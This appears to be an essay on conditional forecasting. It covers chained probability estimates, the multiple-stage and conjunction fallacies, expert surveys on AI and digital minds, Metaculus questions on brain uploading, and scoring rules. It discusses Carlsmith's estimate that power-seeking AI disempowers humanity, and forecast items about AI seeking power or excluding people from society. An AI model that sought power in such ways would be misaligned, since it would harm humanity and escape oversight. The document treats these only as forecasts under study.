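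In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation would produce human-level digital intelligence before other methods did. will_aldred (2024) asked whether uploading would happen by five years after AGI, and the Metaculus forecast was 4.5% as of July 2026. This is far more cautious than the estimate of 7 to 20 months in the memo on emulation and the AI transition. But the memo's estimate was for a well-funded project using human-level AI, while the forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would pay for such a project.

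### Carlsmith's six premises

Some forecasts need a longer chain of conditions. Chalmers's argument about superintelligence had three premises, to which he gave no probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. He was estimating the risk that AI will take power from humanity by 2070 and ruin its future:

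| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
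| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, which means it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises describe a broad transition that nobody chose, so the 5.4% forecast excludes any transition in which people willingly hand their work and decisions to machines.

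Carlsmith rounded the final figure to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%.

Changes this large are normal when many probabilities are multiplied together. Someone who disagreed only slightly with Carlsmith, rating each of the first five premises ten percentage points more likely, would put the risk at 12% instead of 5%.

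New evidence about one step usually affects the others too. Suppose a reader in 2026 raises the first premise to 95% because AI has advanced so quickly. If she leaves the rest alone, she gets 7.5%, but she needs to reconsider all six figures. Carlsmith's deadline is fixed at 2070, so early arrival leaves more time for the later premises to come true. Fast progress may also leave less time to make the systems safe before companies deploy them.

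### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The standard example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each, which makes at most about 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*).

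Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August. The clearer mistake was to keep the later stages at 50% on the assumption that Trump had passed the earlier ones. Some invented figures show how this goes wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is weak and passes each stage 40% of the time. His chance of passing any particular stage is then

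0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate tends to pass all the stages, so his real chance is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11,

or 11%. If he passes the first four, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two is about 72%. Nothing about the candidate has to change for the forecast to rise that far. The first four results have simply shown what kind of candidate he was.

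This adjustment is hard to make in advance, even for someone who knows the probabilities should be conditional. People imagine the earlier stages going well but keep most of their old beliefs about the world. They are also reluctant to give probabilities like 95%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. They can also overlook ways of reaching the outcome without passing through every stage. For example, Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates first.

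Nate Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith had made the same kind of mistake. If people assign each step a probability of about 50% to look reasonable, a chain of n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares suspected that the format influenced it more than the evidence did.

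Carlsmith foresaw the objection and included a version with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, as in the six-premise version. The agreement is modest evidence in his favour, because he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Soares tried both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he thought both were too low. The number of premises affected his estimate even though he was on guard against it, but the effect was far smaller than the gap between his forecast and Carlsmith's, so most of their disagreement was about AI.

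Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use this style of reasoning is too strict. The product is exactly right if the conditional probabilities are right, and a direct guess can involve the same mistakes without showing them. A single surprising election also can't show how often long chains give figures that are too low.

### Detailed stories that seem too likely

People can also make the opposite mistake, judging a detailed story more probable than a vague one. Suppose one forecast for 2100 is that machines do most of the work. Another is that a dying billionaire uploads her mind, her company replaces its staff with copies of her, its rivals do the same, and machines end up doing most of the work. The second forecast may seem more believable because it explains how the transition happens, but it can't be more probable, because the first comes true whenever the second does.

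Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

Putting a number on each detail is a good defence. If the broad transition has a 26% chance, uploads cause it in a fifth of cases, and a tenth of those start with a dying billionaire, the whole story has a chance of about 0.5%. That low figure isn't a reason to doubt the broad transition, which can happen in many other ways.

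People who guard against one fallacy can fall into the other. Arbital warns that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may be more easily persuaded by a long chain of multiplied probabilities. Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really do consist of separate unlikely parts, so it is right to multiply their probabilities. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

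Hanson's scenario, in which uploads transform the economy before other AI can, requires cheap emulations and no human-level AI, and each is less likely given the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that human-level AI still hasn't arrived by some date, and a 50% chance that emulations are cheap by then. Most of the futures with cheap emulations are ones in which AI has arrived and done the research, so suppose emulations are cheap in only 10% of the futures without human-level AI. The chance of both is then 10% of 20%, or 2%. Multiplying 20% by 50% ignores the connection between the steps and gives 10%, which is five times too high. The same mistake made the forecast for the candidate seven times too low.

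### Checking a long chain

It helps to ask whether the steps are sufficient or necessary for the outcome. Carlsmith's six premises are sufficient, since together they describe a catastrophe. The product of their probabilities is therefore a minimum, and other kinds of catastrophe would add to it. Soares suggested also writing a chain for the opposite outcome. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers are competent about safety. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give a 22.5% chance of survival.

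These three steps are supposed to be necessary for survival, so its probability would be at most 22.5%, which would contradict Carlsmith's estimate of a large chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. If he is right, 22.5% isn't a maximum. Writing out both chains lets people examine whether survival requires all three steps, though it doesn't show who is right.

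Carlsmith suggested another remedy in his reply, which is to find whatever connects the steps and give it its own probability. This might have been Trump's skill as a campaigner in the case of his nomination, and is probably AI in the case of uploading.

Suppose the first forecaster splits the narrow transition into three steps. She gives uploading a 60% chance of becoming feasible by 2100, a 50% chance of becoming affordable, and a 50% chance of attracting large numbers of people if it is both. Multiplying these gives 15%, not the 18% she started with. She then realises that AI would help with the first two steps:

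| | Probability | Uploading is feasible | It is affordable, if feasible | Large numbers of people want it, if both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up brain research | 50% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 31.5% |
| It doesn't | 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 4.5% |

The average of the last column is 18%. Her 50% for affordability was an average over all futures, but she needed the average over futures in which uploading is feasible. Most of those have fast AI progress, so the correct figure is 60%. Her original forecast and her longer chain now agree. She has also learned that the narrow transition is seven times as likely if AI greatly speeds up brain research as if it doesn't.

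## How forecasters are asked for conditional judgements

Most of the probabilities in the previous section were invented. To get real ones, researchers have to ask people, and a small change to a question can change which probability they get.

### A condition in the instructions

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some of them had to say when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others had to say when machines would be able to do this for every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The answers went the other way:

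| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| Number of respondents | 1,714 | 774 |

Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may therefore have allowed for a war or other disaster when forecasting occupations, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the 69-year gap. If the forecast for tasks rose steadily from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it was about 30% for 2037, when the forecast for occupations was only 10%. For disruption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to see at least a two-in-three chance of a disaster by 2037, since 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10.

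Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several other explanations. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have taken "occupations" to mean only physical work or, against the instructions, given dates for when employers would adopt the machines.

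Respondents gave very different dates for the same question depending on how they had to answer it. Half were given years and supplied probabilities, such as the chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, while the other half were given probabilities and supplied years. The date by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 34 years away (about 2057) for people who supplied probabilities and 17 years away (about 2040) for people who supplied years. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

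A forecast also depends on who makes it and when. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a later group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

Researchers can also report forecasts as answers to a question they didn't ask. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. It asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, presented the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the share of experts expected to choose "rapid progress" is different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one expert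 is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. Another sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and expects no one to call it rapid otherwise. Both should answer 20%, although the first thinks there is no chance of rapid progress and the second thinks there is a 20% chance.

### Possible in principle, and ever created

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They counted only systems that could benefit or suffer at least as much as a typical human. To make sure participants used this definition, the questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), included a short test. Participants had to recognise that a conscious brain emulation counts and that an AI able to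 do nearly all useful work doesn't necessarily count, because it might not be conscious.

The median probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%, and the median probability that anyone will ever create one was 73%. Someone who gave both answers would think there was an 81% chance of digital minds being created if they are possible (0.73 / 0.90). Her 27% chance that nobody ever creates one would consist of a 10% chance that they are impossible and a 17% chance that they are possible but never created.

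Those 17 points cover several kinds of failure. Participants mentioned that digital minds might be too difficult to build, that a catastrophe might come first, and that governments might ban them or people might decide not to make them. Only the difficulty of building them concerns technical feasibility. Caviola and Saad didn't ask for a separate probability of feasibility, but the two answers still put a limit on it. A digital mind can exist only if building one is feasible, so

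P(created | possible) = P(feasible | possible) × P(created | feasible).

If the product is 81%, neither factor can be below 81%. This person must therefore think that digital minds are probably feasible if they are possible, and that someone will probably create one if it is feasible. She need not think that feasibility would probably lead to a transition, which would take a great many digital minds, or to uploading, since the first digital mind may not be copied from a human brain.

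We can't conclude that the typical expert holds this view, because 90% and 73% may be the answers of different people. An invented group of three shows how misleading it can be to divide one median by another:

| | Possible in principle | Ever created | Created, if possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Ben | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Chloe | 60% | 57% | 95% |
| **Median** | **90%** | **60%** | **90%** |

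Dividing the median for "ever created" by the median for "possible" gives 67%, but the median of the three people's own conditional forecasts is 90%. Medians also may not add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) explains that respondents in surveys of AI researchers had to divide 100% among five possible effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median answers from 2016, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), are 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80%.

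Dividing means is safer than dividing medians. If the same people answered both questions, the ratio of the means is an average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by each person's confidence that digital minds are possible. Caviola and Saad's means were 86.4% and 70.7%, which give about 82%, so the medians weren't misleading in this case.

It can also be unclear whether a question is conditional. Asked how likely it was that the first digital minds would arrive before AGI, experts gave a median of 27.5%, but at least one of them wasn't sure whether to assume that digital minds would arrive at all. Caviola and Saad meant the question to be unconditional. Suppose a forecaster answers 27.5% and thinks there is a 73% chance that digital minds will ever be created. If she read the question as intended, her answer implies a 38% chance that digital minds come before AGI, given that they are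 created. If she instead assumed that they would be created, her unconditional forecast is only 20%.

### Assuming something unlikely

For many of their later questions, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, even if they thought this unlikely. Many probably did, since the median estimate of the chance of any digital mind by 2040 was 40%, and a scenario that also specifies the type can't be more likely than that.

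The advantage is that everyone describes the same future. Without the assumption, one person might picture chatbots in 2030 and another might picture brain emulations in 2090, and their answers would be hard to compare. The experts expected the population of digital minds to grow quickly in the assumed scenario. Caviola and Saad measured its size by its total capacity to benefit or suffer:

| Population equivalent to | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out people who answered "never" |
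|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 498 |

The means are much higher because a few people expected growth to take centuries. The experts also expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, the United States would have produced about 40% of digital minds and China 30%, and that companies would be the main producers. The median estimate of the share designed for conversation with people was 10%, but about a third of participants expected most digital minds to have that role. They generally expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm, and much less for giving them civil rights.

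These forecasts apply only in the assumed scenario. Someone whose answers matched the medians would give at most a 20% chance (0.40 × 0.50) that the scenario comes true and digital minds then reach the equivalent of a billion humans within five years.

Assuming an early date also affects what forecasters infer about how hard digital minds are to create. One participant reasoned that if somebody creates a digital mind as early as 2040, digital minds must be fairly easy to create, or a side effect of ordinary AI progress. Either would lead to many more of them soon afterwards. The fast growth in the table results partly from assuming an early date, so it would be a mistake to expect the same growth if the first digital mind appears in 2090, and a bigger mistake to expect it for uploads. Other participants expected fast growth because the computers used to train an AI system could then run many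 copies of it, while a human emulation might need a large data centre to itself.

Asking about a single scenario also leaves out what forecasters expect if it doesn't occur. Caviola and Saad's later answers provide P(Y|X) but not P(Y|not X), so they can't show how much the scenario matters. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about several scenarios. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 18 people predicted the effects of AI under several hypothetical conditions.

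Caviola and Saad asked about one probability twice, which let them check whether participants were consistent. Early in the survey, participants said how likely it was that anyone would ever create a digital mind. Later, they divided 100% among four possibilities for the first digital mind: a machine-learning system, a brain simulation, some other system, or no digital mind ever. The chance of "never" should equal 100% minus the earlier answer. For 69.5% of participants, the two answers agreed to within five percentage points, but the median for "never" fell from an implied 27% to 20%. Seeing several routes listed separately may have made a digital mind seem more likely. One participant said that thinking about brain simulations made them want to raise an earlier answer.

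Even if the answers are consistent, they may not be representative, because most participants came from research on digital minds, AI or related fields, and people who take digital minds seriously were probably more willing to answer. Specialists in digital minds gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance of a digital mind by 2040, compared with 15% among the seven professional forecasters.

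### Conditional trees

Caviola and Saad chose the condition for their participants. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead asked experts which conditions would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

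An interview lasted about an hour and went roughly like this:

1. The interviewer asks for the probability of the outcome.
2. The expert thinks of events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. Each must have at least a 10% chance of happening.
3. The expert picks the best event and gives a new probability for the outcome, supposing that the event has happened.
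4. The expert repeats this for one or two later dates, often 2050 and 2070, supposing that the earlier events have happened too.

The result is a diagram that branches at each event, depending on whether it happens. The interviewers had to make sure the probability in step 1 was unconditional. People often said something like "if we do nothing from now on, the bad outcome is very probable", which is a forecast with an unlikely condition. In its guide, the team tells interviewers not to accept such an answer as the starting figure. The team later concluded that its interviewers should also have asked how likely each event was. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much the event matters to the overall forecast.

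Writers then turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters gave judgements on all 75, spending about a minute on each, and then spent around 20 minutes on each of the most promising. Eleven experts answered a random selection of these.

### What a question is worth

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer would reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction. This is the same idea as the mutual information in the previous section, given as a percentage of the most that anyone could learn. Let U be extinction and c be the event in the question. The value of the question is

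VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)).

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

D(p, q) = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

An unlikely event can sometimes score very highly, although even an event that would completely change a forecaster's mind can score low if she thinks it will almost certainly not happen. One superforecaster, for example, gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of elections, bank accounts, housing or other parts of ordinary life by 2030, but said this would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By these estimates, the event would happen first in half of the futures in which extinction happens (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, which is half of 0.001). The formula gives about 0.0029 bits. Knowing for certain whether extinction would happen would be worth 0.0114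 bits, so the question scores 25%.

The average scores were much lower. These were the superforecasters' top five:

| Event | Average probability | Average change in the risk of extinction if it happens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 6% | 23 times as high | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of ordinary life | 16% | 13 times as high | 3.6% |
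| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 times as high | 1.7% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 times as high | 1.6% |
| By 2030, experts think that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap to make | 39% | 1.9 times as high | 1.4% |

A popular question about brain emulation, taken from Metaculus for comparison, scored only 0.23%. So these superforecasters thought that news about emulation would be of very little use in estimating the risk of extinction from AI. It might still be very useful in forecasting the narrow transition, because a question's value depends on which outcome is being forecast.

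The second row of the table depends heavily on the person who scored the event at 25%. The other seven answers average about 0.5%. The row also appears to break the rules of probability. If an event with a 16% chance made extinction 13 times as likely, futures with that event would account for more than twice the total risk of extinction. Nobody gave such an answer, but the averages combine one person who thought the event very unlikely but extremely alarming with others who thought it more likely but less alarming. Multiplying these averages is therefore as misleading as dividing medians.

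The experts' best question, with a score of 14.7%, was whether there would still be no "aligned" AGI by 2070, meaning AGI that is highly capable and reliably does what people want. The experts thought a lack of aligned AGI would make extinction about 1.5 times as likely, while the superforecasters thought it would make extinction less likely. Aligned AGI could be absent because every AGI was dangerous or because nobody had built AGI, and the superforecasters may have been thinking mainly of the second possibility. The question needed a condition that separated these two cases.

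On average, McCaslin and colleagues' questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. It isn't surprising that they did better, because the researchers used interviews to look for informative questions, while the websites' users mostly choose questions that interest them. The size of the advantage is very uncertain because only seven or eight people judged most questions.

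### Catching inconsistent answers

McCaslin and colleagues' survey also checked people's answers while they were still able to correct them. It asked for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), from which the rule of total probability gives the chance of extinction if the event doesn't happen:

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(U|c)P(c)] / P(not c).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction, a 40% chance of the event, and a 3% chance of extinction if the event happens. The last two numbers imply a 1.2% chance that both happen, which is more than the 1% total, so the formula gives a negative probability of extinction without the event. The survey asked anyone who gave answers like these to revise them, and the researchers followed up if the new answers were still inconsistent. The check can't show which of the three numbers is wrong or detect numbers that are consistent but badly mistaken.

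In a later, harder exercise, seven of the superforecasters considered four of the top events and estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations in which they could happen or not, along with the chance of extinction in each. A spreadsheet ensured that the probabilities added up to 100% and showed the overall extinction risk they implied. The forecasters' average estimate of the risk was about 11 times as high as before if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times as high if none did.

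By this stage, two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their unconditional forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five had not changed theirs. Imagining the combinations may have helped the two notice risks they had overlooked, or it may have made vivid stories seem too likely. But AI had advanced in the at least seven months since the earlier survey, so the exercise may not have been the cause.

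A consistent conditional forecast can still be hard to interpret. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI shut many people out of ordinary life than if it didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such a warning might frighten governments into acting. P(U|c) reflects both the evidence that AI is dangerous and any safety gained from the response, so a high figure doesn't mean that the event itself would make extinction more likely. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of its projects, experts worried about AI said that a series of warnings in which AI killed many people would lower their estimates of the risk.

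### Agreeing on the condition but not the link

That other project was a debate held in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read, argued online and looked for questions on which their disagreement depended. Neither group's median changed much, with the sceptics' probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 going from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

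The sceptics and the worried group largely agreed about whether the technology would work. The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

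The two groups thought capable AI about equally likely this century, but they disagreed about whether it would lead to a broad transition from humans to machines. One group treated it as nearly sufficient, while the sceptics expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after it arrived. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that even very capable AI would leave a long tail of tasks for people. Asking forecasters only when the technology would arrive would have missed almost all of this disagreement.

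The main-force question was about control rather than work, so it covers only part of the broad transition. The institute also chose people because they disagreed, so the 405-year gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are. The groups also expected to learn little by 2030. The answer to one of the best questions they found that would be settled by then would close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe.

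### Metaculus's questions about uploading

On Metaculus, forecasters choose which questions to answer, and different people write the questions at different times. Nobody has to make a forecast on one page fit a forecast on another. The main questions about uploading had these results:

| Question | Median or probability | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will someone first emulate a whole human brain? | November 2073 | 2042 to 2207 | 173 | October 2025 |
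| Will emulation be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | 1% | – | 434 | October 2025 |
| Will uploading happen before AGI? | 1% | – | 88 | October 2025 |
| Will uploading have happened by five years after AGI? | 1% | – | 76 | November 2025 |
| If someone emulates a brain by 2100, what is the most people who will upload in any five years? | 93,700 | 649 to 17 million | 52 | October 2025 |
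| How much will the first emulation cost per hour it experiences? | $5,306 | $90 to $236,000 | 41 | June 2026 |

The question about the first emulation dates from 2019, and will_aldred wrote the one about the five years after AGI in 2024. Medians move a lot when a question has few forecasters. In March 2025, Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) had a median of 177,000 uploads from 51 forecasters. By October the median had fallen by almost half, with only one more forecaster.

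If uploading happens before AGI, it will also have happened by five years after AGI, so the probability for the later deadline can't be lower than for the earlier one. In late 2025 both forecasts were 1%, which is consistent but leaves almost no chance of uploading in the five years after AGI, when AI could do much of the research.

The forecasts for emulation are harder to reconcile with the 1% for uploading. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast begins in 2042, which implies a 25% chance that someone emulates a human brain by then. Suppose that the emulation is of a particular person and counts as an upload. If the chance of uploading by five years after AGI is only 1%, then in nearly all the cases where emulation arrives by 2042, AGI must have arrived before 2037. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 would have to believe that the chance of uploading rises from 1% by 2037 to 25% by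 2042. Someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2050 can't accept both forecasts, because she would have to give uploading before AGI a chance of about 25%, rather than the 1% in the Metaculus forecast.

Both could avoid the problem by expecting the first emulation to be generic, which wouldn't count as an upload. The mismatch may also arise simply because different people answered the two questions, and some emulation forecasts may date from years when AGI seemed much further away.

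Combining the forecasts gives a rough probability for the narrow transition. The median date for emulation is 2073 and the 75th percentile is 2207, so the chance of an emulation by 2100 is between 50% and 75%. If there is one, there is a 25% chance that at least 17 million people will upload within some five-year period. Multiplying these gives 13% to 19%. Seventeen million people are about 0.2% of the world's population, so whether this would be a narrow transition depends on what "large numbers" means. The question is also due to be settled in 2100, which leaves little time for mass uploading if the first emulation arrives in the 2090s.

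The June 2026 figure in Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* implies that running one emulated person continuously for a year would cost about $46 million. Running 93,700 people would cost about $4.4 trillion a year, so the two medians are hard to believe together unless the price falls a long way after the first emulation. That is quite possible, since the question covers only the first one.

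Metaculus users also forecast how many "digital people" there will be five years after AGI, if there are any. According to Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people* (2024), the median was 800,000 in January 2025 and 375,000 in November 2025. A forecaster who thought there would probably be no digital people by then could still give 375,000 as her conditional median, even though her median over all the futures she considered possible would be zero.

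## How conditional forecasts are bet on and scored

If rain cancels a tennis match, a bookmaker returns the stakes. Conditional forecasts need a similar rule for cases where the condition isn't met.

### Called-off bets

De Finetti's comparison between a conditional statement and a bet also gives a way to measure P(Y|X). The bet is a ticket that pays $1 if X and Y both happen, and nothing if X happens without Y. If X doesn't happen, the seller refunds the price. In the version of his theory in Gilio and Sanfilippo's *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023), your conditional probability is the price at which you would be willing either to buy or to sell the ticket.

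At a fair price p, the ticket returns on average exactly what it costs:

p = 1 × P(X and Y) + 0 × P(X and not Y) + p × P(not X).

Moving the last term to the left gives p × P(X) = P(X and Y), since 1 − P(not X) is P(X). Dividing by P(X) gives

p = P(X and Y) / P(X) = P(Y|X).

The earlier forecaster gave uploading a 5% chance of becoming feasible, and a 1% chance of both becoming feasible and attracting a million users. At her fair price of 20 cents, she would gain 80 cents in 1% of futures, lose 20 cents in 4% and break even in the rest, so her expected gains and losses are equal.

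The refund makes a great deal of difference to the price:

| What the ticket does if uploading never becomes feasible | Her fair price | What the price measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | 1 cent | P(X and Y) |
| Pays $1 | 96 cents | The probability that the material conditional is true |
| Refunds its price | 20 cents | P(Y\|X) |

If she priced the refundable ticket at 30 cents and kept her other figures, a bookmaker could take money from her whatever happened. Suppose the tickets pay $1,000 instead of $1. The bookmaker sells her a refundable ticket for $300. He also sells her a $15 ticket that pays $300 if uploading becomes feasible. He buys from her a $10 ticket that pays $1,000 if uploading becomes feasible and a million people use it. She considers all three prices fair, and he has collected a net $305.

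If uploading attracts a million users, he pays her $1,300 and she pays him $1,000. If it becomes feasible without attracting that many, he pays her $300. If it never becomes feasible, he refunds $300. He keeps $5 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her other figures stay the same, she can avoid it only by pricing the refundable ticket at 20 cents.

Bets on the distant future also have the practical problem that the bettor may not live to collect. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) imagines a ticket worth $10 if there was once life on Mars, and points out that he couldn't cash a winning ticket if nobody discovered the truth in his lifetime. Similarly, someone might think 20 cents is a fair price for the uploading ticket but not want to buy one that nobody will settle until 2100.

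### The Brier score

Forecasters can also compete for a good score instead of money. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

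Someone who forecasts a 20% chance of Y if X happens would score:

- 0.64 if X and Y both happen, because (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64;
- 0.04 if X happens without Y, because (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04;
- nothing at all if X doesn't happen.

The squares are there to reward honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, so her best report is q, which makes the first term zero. If q is 20%, reporting it gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 50% gives 0.25. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) calls a rule strictly proper if only an honest report gets the best expected score. The Brier score stays strictly proper for a conditional forecast as long as X has some chance of happening and the forecaster can't influence whether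 it does.

### When the condition fails

Scoring each person's whole forecast, including the chance that X doesn't happen, might seem better because everyone would always get a score. With three possible results, the Brier score is the sum of three squared errors, one for each result.

Suppose forecaster A gives 2% to X and Y, 8% to X without Y, and 90% to no X. Forecaster B gives 8%, 2% and 90%. They agree that X has a 10% chance, but A's P(Y|X) is 20% and B's is 80%. If X doesn't happen, A scores

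0.02² + 0.08² + (0.90 − 1)² = 0.0004 + 0.0064 + 0.0100 = 0.0168.

B's score contains the same three numbers in a different order, so it is also 0.0168.

| What happens | A's whole forecast | B's whole forecast | A's conditional forecast | B's conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1.7768 | 1.6568 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| X without Y | 1.6568 | 1.7768 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| No X | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | No score | No score |

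A's and B's estimates of the link differ by a factor of four, but both get an excellent score because they correctly doubted that X would happen. A reader who saw only their scores might trust both about what would follow from X, although at least one must be badly wrong.

The whole-forecast score can favour someone for no good reason. A third forecaster who gave 5%, 5% and 90% would score 0.0150 if X failed, beating both A and B. This happens because squaring penalises an uneven split of the 10%, so it isn't evidence that 50% was the best conditional forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the logarithmic score as an example of a strictly proper rule. That score avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. All three gave 90% to no X, so they would tie. No scoring rule can do better,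 since a future without X contains no information about which of them was right about the link.

### How few forecasts get a score

If a forecaster makes 100 conditional forecasts, each on a condition with a 2% chance of being met, two will be scored on average. If the conditions are independent, there is a 13% chance that none will be scored (0.98¹⁰⁰) and a 68% chance that no more than two will. If all 100 forecasts depend on the same condition, such as a working human emulation, there is a 98% chance that none will be scored.

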